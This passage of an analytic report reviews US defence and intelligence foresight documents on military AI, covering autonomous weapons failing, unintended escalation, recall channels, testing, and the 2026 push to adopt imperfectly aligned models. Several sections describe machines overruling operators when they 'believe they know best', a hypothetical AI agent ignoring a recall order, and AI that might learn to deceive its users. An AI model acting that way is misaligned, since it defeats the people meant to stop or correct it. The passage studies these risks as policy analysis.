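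Neither passage describes how an unintended engagement might happen. The chapter's paragraph on AI in warfare says that countries that build AI into their armed forces will gain strong advantages, and that others will develop ways to confuse AI. It does not mention that AI might start a fight without any enemy interference.

In *International*, a chapter on relations between states, the National Intelligence Council says wars between states are likely to escalate faster and with less warning. This leaves less time to respond and increases "pressure to delegate or even automate certain decisionmaking". Cheap sensors will produce more information than officers can absorb, so many armed forces will struggle to give their leaders clear options without AI. The council expects the greater speed to raise the risk of "miscalculation or inadvertent escalation to full-scale war".

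In the 2018 British report, supervision declined as commanders grew more confident in their machines. In this chapter, rivalry has the same effect, since each side automates because the other has become faster, and each step leaves both with less time. But the chapter also says that countries able to "shorten decisionmaking processes" will be better placed in future conflicts. Both may be true, since a navy that confirms shots in five seconds has an advantage over one that takes a minute, but if both take five seconds, they are more likely to start a war by mistake. No country can solve this problem alone, because whichever slows down first is at a disadvantage until the other follows.

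The council doubts that countries will slow down together. It expects them to struggle to agree limits on AI because they define it differently, the same software has civilian and military uses, and companies, often international ones, develop much of it. It thinks incentives for rules could emerge over time, especially if a crisis shows the harm of having none. In the 2017 scenario, too, arms control came only after a nuclear explosion. This prediction may be sound, but it is of little use to planners who want to prevent the crisis.

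The National Intelligence Council says robotics and automated systems are among the developments that "almost certainly will further complicate deterrence calculations", and that many countries lack clear doctrines for new military capabilities. Deterrence depends on rivals knowing roughly what will provoke a response, which they cannot know if a country has not decided when its own automated systems may fire. The Council also says leaders might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing advanced weapons to a surprise attack. Such a strike would be deliberate and would not require a failure of control.

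*New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts* (Bertuca, 2021), a trade press story for defence readers, quoted the council on the advantages and the first strikes but left out its sentences on automated decisions and unintended escalation. One news story is weak evidence of how officials read the report, but it illustrates how easily a reader could miss remarks that take up only a sentence or two in different chapters.

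The technology chapter ends by listing "runaway AI" as an existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council does not define the term, which usually means that humans lose control to the system. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence attributed the fear of a rogue AI to unnamed others, whereas the council includes runaway AI in its own list. But the council treats all four dangers as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and advises identifying risks and planning for them in advance. It does not connect runaway AI with AGI, which it defines earlier in the chapter, or with the pressure to automate military decisions.

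AI is also missing from the short descriptions of the five scenarios in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*. The scenarios are a revival of democracy, a directionless world, economic rivalry between the United States and China, a world of separate blocs, and a global food catastrophe that forces countries to cooperate. The nuclear war in the 2017 edition also brought rivals together, but AI contributed to that war, whereas climate events and environmental damage cause the food catastrophe.

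### Weapons that "wander off"

The National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield*, a supporting paper on how armed forces may fight by 2040, gives the most concrete account of military AI failing. The *Global Trends* team wrote it with outside experts and intelligence analysts. The paper describes autonomy as a technology that lets existing vehicles and weapons work with less human interaction, for longer, and in deadlier places.

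The council points out that AI is very good at "well-bounded tasks" but makes mistakes when it meets confusing or unexpected input. It then imagines autonomous weapons that become overwhelmed in the chaos of combat and "shut down, wander off, or even begin targeting friendly forces". These weapons malfunction because the battlefield does not resemble the conditions their makers prepared them for. They have no aims of their own, and the failure requires no enemy interference.

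"Overwhelmed" could mean that a weapon receives more information than it can process, or that the information is unlike anything in its training data. Faster computers would help only with the first problem. Suppose developers trained a robotic gun to recognise friendly vehicles from thousands of photographs of clean, undamaged ones. After a day of fighting, the real vehicles are covered in mud and one has lost its turret. The gun may classify them as hostile even if it has plenty of time to examine them. The council's remark about unexpected input suggests that it mainly means the second problem.

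The three outcomes have very different consequences. A weapon that shuts down harms nobody directly, but it may leave the soldiers behind it without protection, and an enemy who learned what triggers the shutdown could disable it at will. A weapon that wanders off could fall into enemy hands or cross a border. A weapon that attacks its own side kills the people who rely on it, which is probably why the council lists this outcome last and introduces it with "even". Engineers would want every failure to be a shutdown. That requires software that can detect when its classifications are unreliable, but a gun that has wrongly classified a muddy vehicle as hostile may detect no uncertainty.

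The council's example of a gun that mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones describes a serious failure of control, but one with no obvious effect on relations between states. The council does not mention that the gun could just as easily mistake a bus full of civilians or a neutral neighbour's patrol for a hostile target. An attack on the patrol could start a war.

The passage also presents the failure as an obstacle to using AI. The scenario illustrates the "hurdles and shortcomings" that AI must overcome "to meet its full potential on the battlefield". NATO's scientists took much the same view in 2023, when they worried that unreliable systems would deprive the alliance of AI's benefits. On this view the remedy is better technology, and the passage does not discuss ways to limit the damage while the technology is still poor, such as preventing a weapon from firing outside a fixed area,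 having it switch itself off after a set time, or giving it a recall signal that works even when its other software fails.

### Human approval and escalation in the same paper

Earlier in the paper, the National Intelligence Council says that some countries may see no need for a person to take part in decisions to fire. It concludes that by 2040 truly autonomous weapons could roam the battlefield and choose their own targets. It does not name the countries or say whether the United States might be one of them.

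The foresight reports give three explanations of why people might stop approving attacks, and each calls for a different response. Here the cause is a government's attitude, which diplomacy or international law might change. In the council's main report and NATO's 2023 edition, the cause is speed, so the response would have to give people more time or restrict what machines may do without them. In the British paper of 2026, people hand over decisions once AI has "verifiably" outperformed them, so the quality of the tests becomes critical. A government sincerely committed to human approval could still abandon it because of speed or AI's better performance.

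In the paper's section on escalation, the council warns that advanced weapons and hostile acts short of war could lead to "unintended escalation into direct inter-state conflict". Its examples are hypersonic missiles, which leaders might use first for fear of losing them, and "grey zone" activities such as cyberattacks and the use of private military companies, to which a rival may respond more strongly than expected. The opening paragraph includes automation and AI among the technologies that will raise the risk of escalation as they spread, but the council does not explain in the later section what part they would play.

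The paper therefore contains three warnings that the council does not connect. Weapons may malfunction in confusing conditions, some countries may remove the people who could catch the mistake, and conflicts may escalate without anyone intending it. All three could combine in the example of the strait. A government might decide that its thirty patrol boats no longer need an operator's confirmation to fire. A storm then scatters a fishing fleet across the boats' patrol area. One boat's software, which has never encountered a situation like this, mistakes a foreign coastguard ship for an attacker, and the boat sinks it. The government did not order the attack and may need days to find out why it happened, while the other side wants an explanation within the hour.

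Two other developments the council describes would make the problem worse. Under "distributed warfare", it expects armed forces to spread out and coordinate through communications networks, and warns that damage to the network could leave "a disconnected and broken mosaic". The council's concern is combat power, but nobody could recall armed machines that had lost their connection. It also suggests that private military companies might be the first to use advanced weapons because they are free of the "bureaucracies, doctrines, and traditions" of state forces, and that some might rent out robotic weapons. Those bureaucracies include the people who test weapons and decide who may use them. If a hired robot malfunctioned and attacked the wrong country, the government that hired it might also struggle to convince anyone that the attack was a mistake, since governments often hire such companies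 to deny responsibility.

| Passage | Who loses control | Cause | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War scenario, 2017 | National leaders | AI advisers misread warnings as threats | Nuclear use, close to a full exchange | Arms control, after the war |
| Faster conflict, 2021 | Leaders and commanders | Less time, pressure to automate | Miscalculation, inadvertent escalation | None in the passage |
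| Confused weapons, 2021 | Forces using the weapons | Unfamiliar or excessive input | Weapons stop, stray or attack their own side | Better technology, by implication |
| "Runaway AI", 2021 | People in general | Not explained | Damage to life on a global scale | Advance planning |

In the 2021 documents, the council explains the cause most clearly where the harm is smallest. It describes the confused weapons in enough detail for a programme manager to start work on the problem, but gives no such starting point for runaway AI. The 2017 scenario is the exception, because it describes a specific failure with a disastrous result. The council could write it because fiction does not require the evidence that an analytic judgement does.

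### Why the series stopped

ODNI closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, in August 2025. Its main stated reasons were that the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and that the "deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. Staff of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had reviewed the draft 2025 edition. ODNI criticised the draft's analytic standards and objected that its agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

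Breaking analytic standards would be a good reason to hold back a report. Conflicting with a president's priorities is a different complaint, because an honest long-range assessment may well identify dangers that a government would rather not spend money on. ODNI gave no example of either fault, and outsiders cannot judge whether the charges are fair without seeing the draft.

The closure was part of a reorganisation meant to shrink the office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI listed expected savings from several of the cuts, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group. It also told its research agency, which funds experimental technology, to focus on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' work. *Global Trends* therefore ended partly because of a dispute about one draft and partly because ODNI was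 turning away from long-range work.

Critics disputed the charge of partisanship. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* collects several replies that first appeared in the New York Times. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff "basically offensive and wrong". Former officials said that the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. These officials and Sullivan had served earlier administrations and had their own reasons to defend the work, but the climate explanation is consistent with ODNI's complaint about the president's priorities.

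Neither side has mentioned AI in the public argument. There is no sign that anyone suppressed the report because of its content on military AI, and no way to know whether the draft contained anything new on the subject. By 2025 the team could have drawn on more than two years of experience with LLMs, far more evidence than the 2021 team had.

The National Intelligence Council's *Download the Book* page still lists *Global Trends 2040* as the current edition. No edition written after the arrival of LLMs is public. Straight Arrow News points out that a revival would be difficult, because the group used to prepare each report under one administration and publish it in the first months of the next. If nobody restarts the work before a new president takes office in January 2029, that president will have no draft to publish. If a new team then took two years, as the 2017 report did, it would finish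 in 2031, a decade after the last edition.

### AI in the annual threat assessments

The annual threat assessment, which Congress requires by law, covers dangers to the United States. It presents the intelligence agencies' coordinated view, which *Global Trends* did not, so its statements on AI carry more authority than those in the foresight report.

In the 2024 assessment, the agencies were mainly concerned with what hostile governments might do with AI. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares three years of assessments, they wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age". They warned that it might help develop new chemical weapons, and new materials that would strengthen the Chinese or Russian armed forces. They also expected authoritarian governments to use it for surveillance, fake content and repressing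 critics abroad, and they named generative AI, which includes LLMs. At the accompanying hearing, officials spoke about election interference, propaganda videos from the Arabian Peninsula and Russian influence operations in Ukraine.

All of these dangers involve AI that does what its user wants. A government that uses a chatbot to write propaganda, for example, has full control of it, and the harm comes from how the government uses it. Keeping technology away from adversaries and improving the detection of fake videos might help, but neither would make a weapon easier to stop.

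The 2025 assessment focused more on competition. Defense One reports that it covered Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, and China's national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. It mentioned Russian deepfakes but did not describe their purpose or effects. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes a wider change between the two years, from listing separate threats to describing how America's adversaries strengthen one another by working together. This change also directed attention towards rival states and left little reason to discuss whether the technology itself might fail.

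ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026, calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and describes the global interest in generative AI. It then says it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and adds in the same sentence that people must also keep control of how AI is used. These are different requirements. Operators have lost control of a patrol boat if it ignores a recall order. Even when the boat obeys every order, its use is not under control if a junior officer uses it to threaten a ferry.

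The other passage follows a list of military and intelligence uses. The ODNI says that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, and that it could make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It says these applications carry risks that "require careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment. Defense One singles this out as a warning about autonomy in war and mentions no similar warning in the two previous assessments.

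The warning places some of the danger in AI systems themselves, including American ones, which is unusual in a document about threats from abroad. But "risk of AI autonomy" could refer to a confused weapon that fires on its own side, an operator who cannot keep up, or an agent that resists its instructions. The proposed remedy, "human engineering", is just as broad. It might mean careful work by engineers, or designing systems around the needs of their users, which would specifically address lost supervision. The agencies want these risks dealt with before broad deployment, but the same paragraph has just described AI in use in war.

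Most of the AI section is about competition. The agencies write that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", that China is the "most capable competitor", and that other powers' progress challenges American security and prosperity. They do not discuss whether the effort to stay ahead could leave less time for the careful engineering they ask for. Elsewhere they observe that the war in Ukraine has sped up tactical adaptation, with both sides producing new measures and countermeasures "in the span of weeks". An army that updates its drones every few weeks has only a few weeks to test each version, so the assessment itself contains evidence of a conflict between speed and care.

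The section does not use the term "large language model" or mention AI agents. It describes generative AI as a producer of text, images, audio and video, which was the usual description in 2023. By early 2026 developers had also connected these models to tools and given them long tasks to complete, and this ability to act makes control of LLMs a military question. A user can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but not orders that an agent has sent to thirty boats. The testimony at the hearing was more up to date. Gabbard told senators that criminals had used an AI tool the previous August to extort money or concessions from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. In this example too, the threat came from hostile people using a tool that worked.

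Defense One was more struck that the assessment barely mentions AI in disinformation and election interference, which had been prominent in 2024. It links this to the administration's wider retreat from work against misinformation. If that is right, the assessment's treatment of AI can change with the government as well as with the threat, and a later edition might drop the new sentences on human control too.

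### What a one-year assessment cannot replace

The ODNI says that its 2026 assessment focuses on threats "primarily during the next year", although it includes some that need early attention to prevent greater dangers later. A short horizon has advantages for AI, because the technology has changed so quickly that the 2021 chart of AI's progress was out of date within two years. An annual document can correct such mistakes the following year, whereas *Global Trends* could do so only after four years.

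Ships and habits of command last much longer than software. A navy that orders patrol boats now must soon decide whether they need a separate recall channel. An annual assessment could help the navy's planners by reporting that a rival has started to jam radio links. It would be unlikely to cover how an operator's judgement changes after ten years of confirming recommendations that are nearly always right, because the change in any single year is too small to count as a threat.

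Foresight reports and threat assessments also differ in whose failures they cover. A threat assessment covers dangers to the United States, most of which come from others, whereas loss of control often begins with a government's own weapons, operators and contractors. A foresight report can describe how any country's armed forces, including those of the United States, might automate under pressure, but a threat assessment can include this only as an aside, as the 2026 assessment did.

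An assessment has little room for possible events that intelligence does not yet support. In 2017 the agencies had no evidence that AI advisers would contribute to a nuclear war in 2028, so they could not have written that they would. But the National Intelligence Council could describe the war as one possible future and invite officials to test their plans against it. An official in 2026 who wanted a similar exercise for AI agents would have to use the old scenario, which includes no AI agents, or look outside the intelligence agencies for a new one.

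## US Department of Defense outlooks and the mandate to study AGI

In June 2016 a board of advisers gave the US Department of Defense detailed advice on how people can notice, correct and stop an autonomous system that goes wrong. The armed forces' joint outlook on future war, published a month later, has little on the subject. In 2021 an independent commission explained how AI could widen a crisis that neither side wanted. By January 2026 the department's official position was that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. By then, however, Congress had also ordered the department to study AGI and how people could override it.

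These documents differ in authority. The joint outlook and the Army's pamphlets are foresight documents. The advisers and the commission recommended policies, which the department was free to ignore. The 2026 strategy directs the department's staff, and the order to study AGI is law.

### Robots in the joint outlook

The US Joint Staff's Joint Force Development directorate wrote *The Joint Force in a Contested and Disordered World* (2016), better known as *Joint Operating Environment 2035*. The report draws on *Global Trends*, NATO's *Strategic Foresight Analysis* and both British series. Because these reports partly repeat one another, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

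The directorate expects that by 2035 robots will work in swarms, make autonomous decisions and "deliver lethal force". It seldom mentions AI by name. In one passage that does, it expects swarms and hypersonic weapons to speed up fighting, and armed forces to respond by developing AI to manage the battle. NATO's 2023 edition also treats fast machines as the remedy for other fast machines.

The clearest failure of control is in the chapter on cyberspace, which says states may learn to inflict physical damage through "connected and compromised robotic and autonomous systems". Here the owners lose control because an enemy has hacked their machines and made them malfunction. The remedies elsewhere in the outlook are better protection, spare network capacity and automated defences. Those defences would have to react faster than a person could, so somebody would need to decide beforehand what they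 may do.

Joint Force Development describes adversaries as more likely than the United States to let machines make lethal decisions. But it also suggests that "autonomous infantry/patrol robotic systems" could help provide enough patrols if American forces had to restore order in a failed state. The passage does not mention that a patrol among frightened civilians is one of the hardest places for software to judge who is a threat.

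The outlook treats escalation as a matter between states. For example, attacking missiles that an adversary bases on its own territory could lead to nuclear war. The directorate also sees a higher risk that rival forces will collide or interfere with one another in contested seas and airspace. Two pages later, the outlook predicts "combined swarms" of uncrewed vehicles on the seabed, under water, on the surface and in the air. It does not connect these swarms to the risk of collision, although more vehicles in the same strait would mean more chances of a collision, with no crew on board to explain what happened.

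It also calls for American forces to confuse adversaries' sensors while avoiding "triggers for more open conflict". These aims can conflict because the side that confuses a sensor cannot choose whether the sensor shows nothing or shows an attack that is not happening.

### Control as trust

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the secretary of defense independent advice, looked at autonomy from an engineer's point of view. The department had asked what stood in the way of using autonomy more widely, and the board concluded that the department should adopt it faster. The study includes rough forecasts of what machines will be able to do, but most of it is advice on how to design, buy and test them.

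The board defines autonomy as delegation, in which someone authorises a machine to make a decision and act "within specific boundaries". NATO's definition depends instead on the absence of human interference. The difference is useful in practice because an engineer can test whether a machine stays within its boundaries. Under the board's definition, a patrol boat that leaves its assigned area has exceeded its authority, however skilfully it navigates.

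The board treats control as a question of trust. It expects designers to build a system that does its job reliably. Once the system is in service, users have to be able to tell whether it is still inside its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions it can handle, and to act if it is not.

The study names four properties that make this possible. *Observability* means an operator can see what state the machine is in, for example whether the boat's navigation signals look genuine. *Predictability* means the machine gives enough warning of what it will do next. *Directability* means people or other machines can correct or stop it in time. *Auditability* means it keeps a record of its reasons that investigators can understand afterwards. The first three together come very close to controllability. The board assumes that something will go wrong "sooner or later", so it considers the ability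 to intervene necessary even when a system is well designed.

The properties help diagnose failures. The operator with thirty boats could have recalled any of them, so the boats were directable. The failure occurred because one person could not observe thirty boats at once, so a better recall button would not have helped.

People and machines can also work towards different goals without the operator realising it. The board points to airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to continue an approach while the flight computer was acting to abandon it and climb away. It recommends better training, and machines that can better detect what the operator wants. These measures would help with misunderstandings, but less with cases like the earlier example, in which the AI agent followed the frigate despite receiving a clear order to come home.

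The board also calls it "well documented" that people busy with another task cannot suddenly take over in an emergency and diagnose a complex problem that automation has been handling. It suggests having machines explain what they are doing and training people and machines together, so that each can partly predict how the other will behave. This explains lost supervision better than the usual advice to keep a person in the loop.

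Its own diagram of human oversight is less reassuring. A person *in* the loop confirms the machine's actions and blocks any that fall outside its design limits, but a person *on* the loop may allow such actions to take advantage of opportunities as they arise. The person on the loop can therefore loosen limits that the designers set and the testers checked, perhaps during combat.

### When the machine overrules the person

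In the study's section on cyber security, the board writes that designers may let a machine take control from its human supervisor when it "believes it knows best", when it is protecting people or equipment, or when its instructions are contradictory. People then describe the machine as "out of control", which the board calls "literally correct, but emotionally loaded".

Such a feature can be justified, as when an aircraft overrules its unconscious pilot and pulls up to avoid a mountain. But a machine with this feature might also reject a correct order, as might the systems in NATO's 2023 edition that judge their operators' input. The board mentions these features because an enemy could exploit them, and the section sets no limit on when a machine may overrule a person.

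The board points out that an enemy who can imitate the signal can exploit fail-safe and return-to-base functions, a problem that simpler calls for human control don't address. If the other navy learned to forge the recall order, it could send all thirty patrol boats home before an attack. Making recall harder would protect against forged orders, but a tired officer might then struggle to send a real one. The answer is probably a separate, well-protected channel, which costs money and has to be part of the design from the start.

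### Testing a machine that changes

The Defense Science Board says the department's testing methods are inadequate for software that learns and adapts, a problem NATO's scientists also raised in 2023. The board adds that there may be no single correct answer to check the software's output against. Groups of machines are also difficult to test, because they may behave together in ways that no test of a single machine would reveal.

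The board proposes testing throughout a system's life. Engineers would run thousands of simulated cases, measure how often the system meets the standard, and then test it in the real world at the edges of its range to check whether the simulation was accurate. Independent "red teams" would attack it from first concept to use in the field. The board recommends starting with logistics software, because experts can judge fairly quickly whether a delivery plan is good. That is sensible, but much harder testing problems remain. Unlike the effects of a bad plan for delivering spare parts, those of a bad judgement about a foreign captain's intentions may have no agreed measure.

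One proposal would put a simulator on the machine to try out each incoming command and check the result against a set of rules before the machine acted. This could catch a forged order to ram a ferry. It might also restrain an AI agent that had learned to ignore its operators, but only if the agent could not alter the simulator or the rules. It would offer little protection in situations the rules did not cover.

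The board also finds autonomy most valuable where decisions must be quick, data are plentiful and varied, communications are unreliable, actions are complex, missions are dangerous, or the work goes on for a long time. Several of these conditions also make supervision difficult. A person cannot approve a decision that must be made in a tenth of a second, or recall a submarine that is out of contact. Testing beforehand is therefore often most important for the tasks where autonomy is most useful.

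For example, the board proposes an automated cyber defence with sensors in American systems, attackers' systems and those of "unwitting" third parties whose computers an attacker is using. Software would devise responses, check them against law and policy, and carry out the permitted ones without waiting for a person. Possible targets include the attacker's weapon and the infrastructure behind it. The board wants to demonstrate "acceptable levels of unintended consequences", but its proposal considers only American rules. A government that finds foreign software attacking a computer on its territory may not care that those rules allowed it, so the system could cause inadvertent escalation even if every part worked as designed.

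### Trust and public relations

Like NATO's scientists, the board warns against both too much trust and too little. But its main purpose is to speed up adoption, which affects its advice. It recommends that every autonomous programme have a communications plan to "anticipate cultural objections", and worries that scientists' warnings about AI could cause a backlash against harmless systems. Honest publicity about safety measures can help people judge a system, but it can also raise public trust in a system that does not deserve it, so it is no substitute for test results.

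The team says it grappled with whether saving soldiers' lives could make the United States "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives". The UK Ministry of Defence raised the same possibility in 2015. Perfectly controllable weapons would strengthen this effect, since leaders would have less to fear from using them.

### The Army's first pamphlet

The US Army Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) published *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare* in October 2019. In its forecast, rivals use new technology and methods to challenge American forces until about 2035. From 2035 to 2050, no country has a lasting advantage, and the Army may face an enemy whose forces rely on AI.

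TRADOC suggests that AI "may be the most disruptive technology of our time". "Disruptive" here refers to AI's effects on society and war, not to the behaviour of any system. "Unpredictable" describes what may happen when technologies such as AI, robotics and quantum computing combine. The opening chapters mention one weakness of AI, which is that gaps in the information limit what it can do for commanders where data are scarce. This warning is useful for a unit entering an unfamiliar city, but it does not cover an AI system that fills those gaps with confident guesses.

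The command also describes the "singularity" as the point where AI and machines can outperform the human mind. It says that even if this has not happened, AI and human–machine teams will have opened "new possibilities". The Army treats the prospect as extending what armies can do, and doesn't consider whether people could still direct machines that outperform them.

These chapters therefore offer few answers to the four questions, and none describes a loss of control over an AI system. The risk they describe is that the Army might lose its advantage because rivals modernise, and could then be defeated or fail to enter a conflict in time. The remedies they propose are training and modernisation.

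### How autonomous weapons could widen a crisis

The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, gave a much fuller account of escalation. Congress set up the commission in 2018 as an independent body. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. The report was written to recommend policy rather than as a foresight study, but it contains the reasoning that the outlooks lack.

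The argument is that AI makes operations faster and more automated, which leaves less time to calm a crisis. A weapon may not perform as intended, or may interact with a rival's autonomous weapons in ways that nobody has tested. People or machines may also misread what the other side is doing. Any of these could start an exchange that neither government chose, and the speed of operations would make it harder to stop.

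The point about interaction is the most important because better engineering in one country cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose the navies on both sides of a strait have armed patrol boats that return fire automatically. Each navy has tested its own boats thoroughly, but not against the other's. A faulty sensor makes one boat fire a warning shot, a boat on the other side classifies it as an attack, and several boats are sinking before an officer has read the first alert. The first shot is accidental escalation. If a government believes the shot was ordered and launches a deliberate reprisal, the error becomes a political crisis. The Flash Crash of 2010 followed a similar pattern, but a stock exchange can suspend trading, while no equivalent authority can halt the fighting in a strait.

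The commission proposed remedies for different parts of this sequence. It said the United States should state clearly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The United States should also discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries, and agree standards with allies for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. The commission also raised the idea of automated "tripwires", which would prevent systems from escalating in certain situations without human approval. For the longer term, it wanted research into ways to verify arms control agreements on AI and to stop dangerous systems from spreading.

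A tripwire would probably help most with the patrol boats, since it would work at the speed of the weapons. Both boats could have a rule against firing more than once without an order. But each side would want proof that the other's boats obeyed the rule, and software is easy to change after an inspection. A nuclear commitment is easier to state but also hard to verify. A person with two minutes to judge an AI system's warning may add little protection.

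The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that rivals would comply and saw no good way to check. It also believed that existing American procedures could produce safe and lawful weapons. This belief is in some tension with its own argument that encounters between different countries' weapons could escalate into unintended war, because procedures that certify one country's weapon cannot certify how it will interact with another's.

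| Document | Who loses control? | Cause | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint outlook, 2016 | Owners of hacked machines | Enemy interference | Physical damage | Protected networks, automated defences |
| Science Board study, 2016 | Operators and commanders | Learning software, poor interfaces, unfamiliar conditions, hacking | Wrong targets, mission failure, loss of public confidence | Lifelong testing, red teams, the ability to intervene |
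| Army pamphlet, 2019 (opening chapters) | Nobody | None given | None given | None given |
| AI commission, 2021 | Governments in a crisis | Speed, faults, untested interactions, misread signals | Unintended escalation | Human nuclear decisions, talks, shared standards, tripwires |

### The Army changes its subject

The Army studied future warfare again several times after 2019. In the foreword to *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)*, TRADOC recalled its earlier description of a battlefield "dominated by new technologies and new approaches to warfare". The interim study's subtitle, *Great Power Competition, Crisis, and Conflict*, already put rivalry between states first.

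The U.S. Army replaced the 2019 pamphlet in August 2024 with what it calls "a complete update" (*New operational environment study focuses on large-scale combat operations*). The new pamphlet describes twelve conditions of large-scale combat and five implications for how the Army trains and operates (Melling, 2024, *Update To Operational Environment Highlights LSCO Conditions and Implications*). It looks ahead to 2034, whereas the 2019 pamphlet looked ahead to 2050.

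This is a later edition, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably influenced the change of subject more than LLMs did. A ten-year view suits an army that may have to fight soon, and it makes the advice easier to test against current wars, but it leaves out the years in which the earlier pamphlet predicted AI would change war most. Loss of control to an AI system may come sooner than 2034, but a planner buying equipment for the 2040s needs a longer view.

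The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report* (2023) looks further ahead. It describes four possible worlds in 2040 (continued growth, transformational, constrained and collapse) and considers what each would mean for the main functions of a joint force. It came out in March 2023, the same month as NATO's edition, and both are too early to be good evidence of what planners thought of LLMs.

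### Language models at the commander's side

*Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), a student report from the US Army War College, shows the influence of LLMs much more clearly. It answers a question from General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, about how combining people and machines would change war between 2030 and 2040. (DOTMLPF-P refers to the areas the US military reviews when it changes a force, including doctrine, training, equipment and policy.) The five officers who wrote it interviewed specialists, reviewed published work and used ChatGPT and other AI tools, whose answers they checked. The report carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so it is weaker evidence of official thinking than the Army's pamphlets.

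Unlike the British foresight teams, the team attaches probabilities to its judgements. It says the integration of people and machines is "highly likely", which it defines as 71 to 85%, to fundamentally reshape warfare in the 2030s. It rates its overall confidence as moderate. The numbers make the forecast clearer, but "fundamentally reshape" is so broad that the forecast would be hard to score in 2040.

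In the 2016 documents, autonomous systems mostly steer vehicles, search data or defend networks. Frazier and colleagues expect LLMs and "large action models", which carry out tasks as well as produce text, to analyse reports and other unstructured information for commanders in real time. The risk of losing control therefore extends from operators who watch vehicles to commanders who receive persuasive advice.

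The team thinks that people and AI together could combine human ethics with decisions at "near-machine speed". It cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Deloitte and includes a Deloitte figure about how AI and human oversight can make services fairer and more inclusive. This is thin support for a claim about combat. A commander who has to decide at nearly the speed of a machine has no time to consider the ethics, and may only be able to confirm what the AI proposes.

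The team's more practical idea is a "playbook". The commander picks a play, as a quarterback does in American football, and the machines carry it out. This resembles the British ministry's later phrase "human-starting-the-loop". A playbook could preserve a good deal of control if each play had clear limits and the commander could stop it halfway. But war lacks football's referees and pauses between plays, and an enemy has every reason to change the situation after the commander has called a play.

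Frazier and colleagues also consider it virtually certain that soldiers will form strong bonds with machines, particularly as machines become able to converse. Automation bias is usually explained by a machine's record of being right, but an officer may also accept a chatbot's advice because refusing feels like letting down a colleague. The team recommends protocols to manage the bias but does not describe them.

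In the same passage, the team raises a more serious concern, citing James Johnson, a specialist in AI and nuclear policy at the University of Aberdeen. AI could be programmed to show or hide human-like traits, "or might independently learn" to do so, possibly for deception such as false-flag operations. If an AI system learned to deceive its own users, they would be close to losing control to it. But people use false-flag operations against their enemies, so the team may mean deception that serves the system's owner. The only remedy the team offers is to manage soldiers' attitudes, but even a well-trained soldier cannot correct a system that hides what it is doing.

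The team is more hopeful about crises. It expects AI to become a standard aid in resolving emergencies, citing a diplomatic foundation's research on simulated conversations and strategic reasoning. An LLM could help a negotiator prepare by playing the other side. The AI advisers in the National Intelligence Council's 2017 war scenario illustrate how the same kind of tool could fail, a danger the key findings on crisis management do not discuss.

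### The Office of Net Assessment and the 2026 strategy

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, which had compared the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals since 1973. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities. The closure interrupted one of the few long-range efforts in Washington, five months before the intelligence agencies cancelled *Global Trends*. Most of the office's work was classified, so its effect on the public treatment of AI is hard to judge.

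Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, has a much shorter horizon. (The administration has called the Department of Defense the "Department of War" since September 2025.) The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven fast-moving projects, including one on swarms and one on AI agents that would help manage battles, from planning a campaign to attacking a target. It also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and for contracts that allow the department to use them for any lawful purpose.

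Its central judgement on control is that the department must accept the risks of imperfect alignment because the risks of moving too slowly are greater. There is a serious case for this, since no developer can promise perfect alignment and a force that held out for it would wait indefinitely while rivals gained experience. Many uses also tolerate some error. If a model misreads a maintenance manual, for example, a mechanic will probably notice.

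But the comparison is too general to guide decisions about weapons. "Imperfect alignment" could describe a model that agrees too readily with the officer using it, or an agent that disables its recall channel. The harm depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do. A department could sensibly accept an imperfect model for drafting letters and reject the same model for choosing targets, and a single ranking of the two risks hides that choice.

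The Defense Science Board also wanted faster adoption in 2016, but it argued that this depended on trust, which required testing throughout a system's life. The 30-day deadline leaves very little time to run thousands of simulations, check them in the field and let a red team attack the result. If the deadline applies to a new model inside a battle-management system, the department will have to test while the system is in use or rely heavily on the developer's tests. A developer can test whether its model follows instructions in general, but it may not know the weapons, codes and enemy tricks that the model will encounter.

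The rule on lawful use settles whether the government or the company that made a model decides what the department may do with it. This is separate from whether the model is reliable, since an AI agent can misidentify a ship even in a legal operation that the contract permits.

### The order to study AGI

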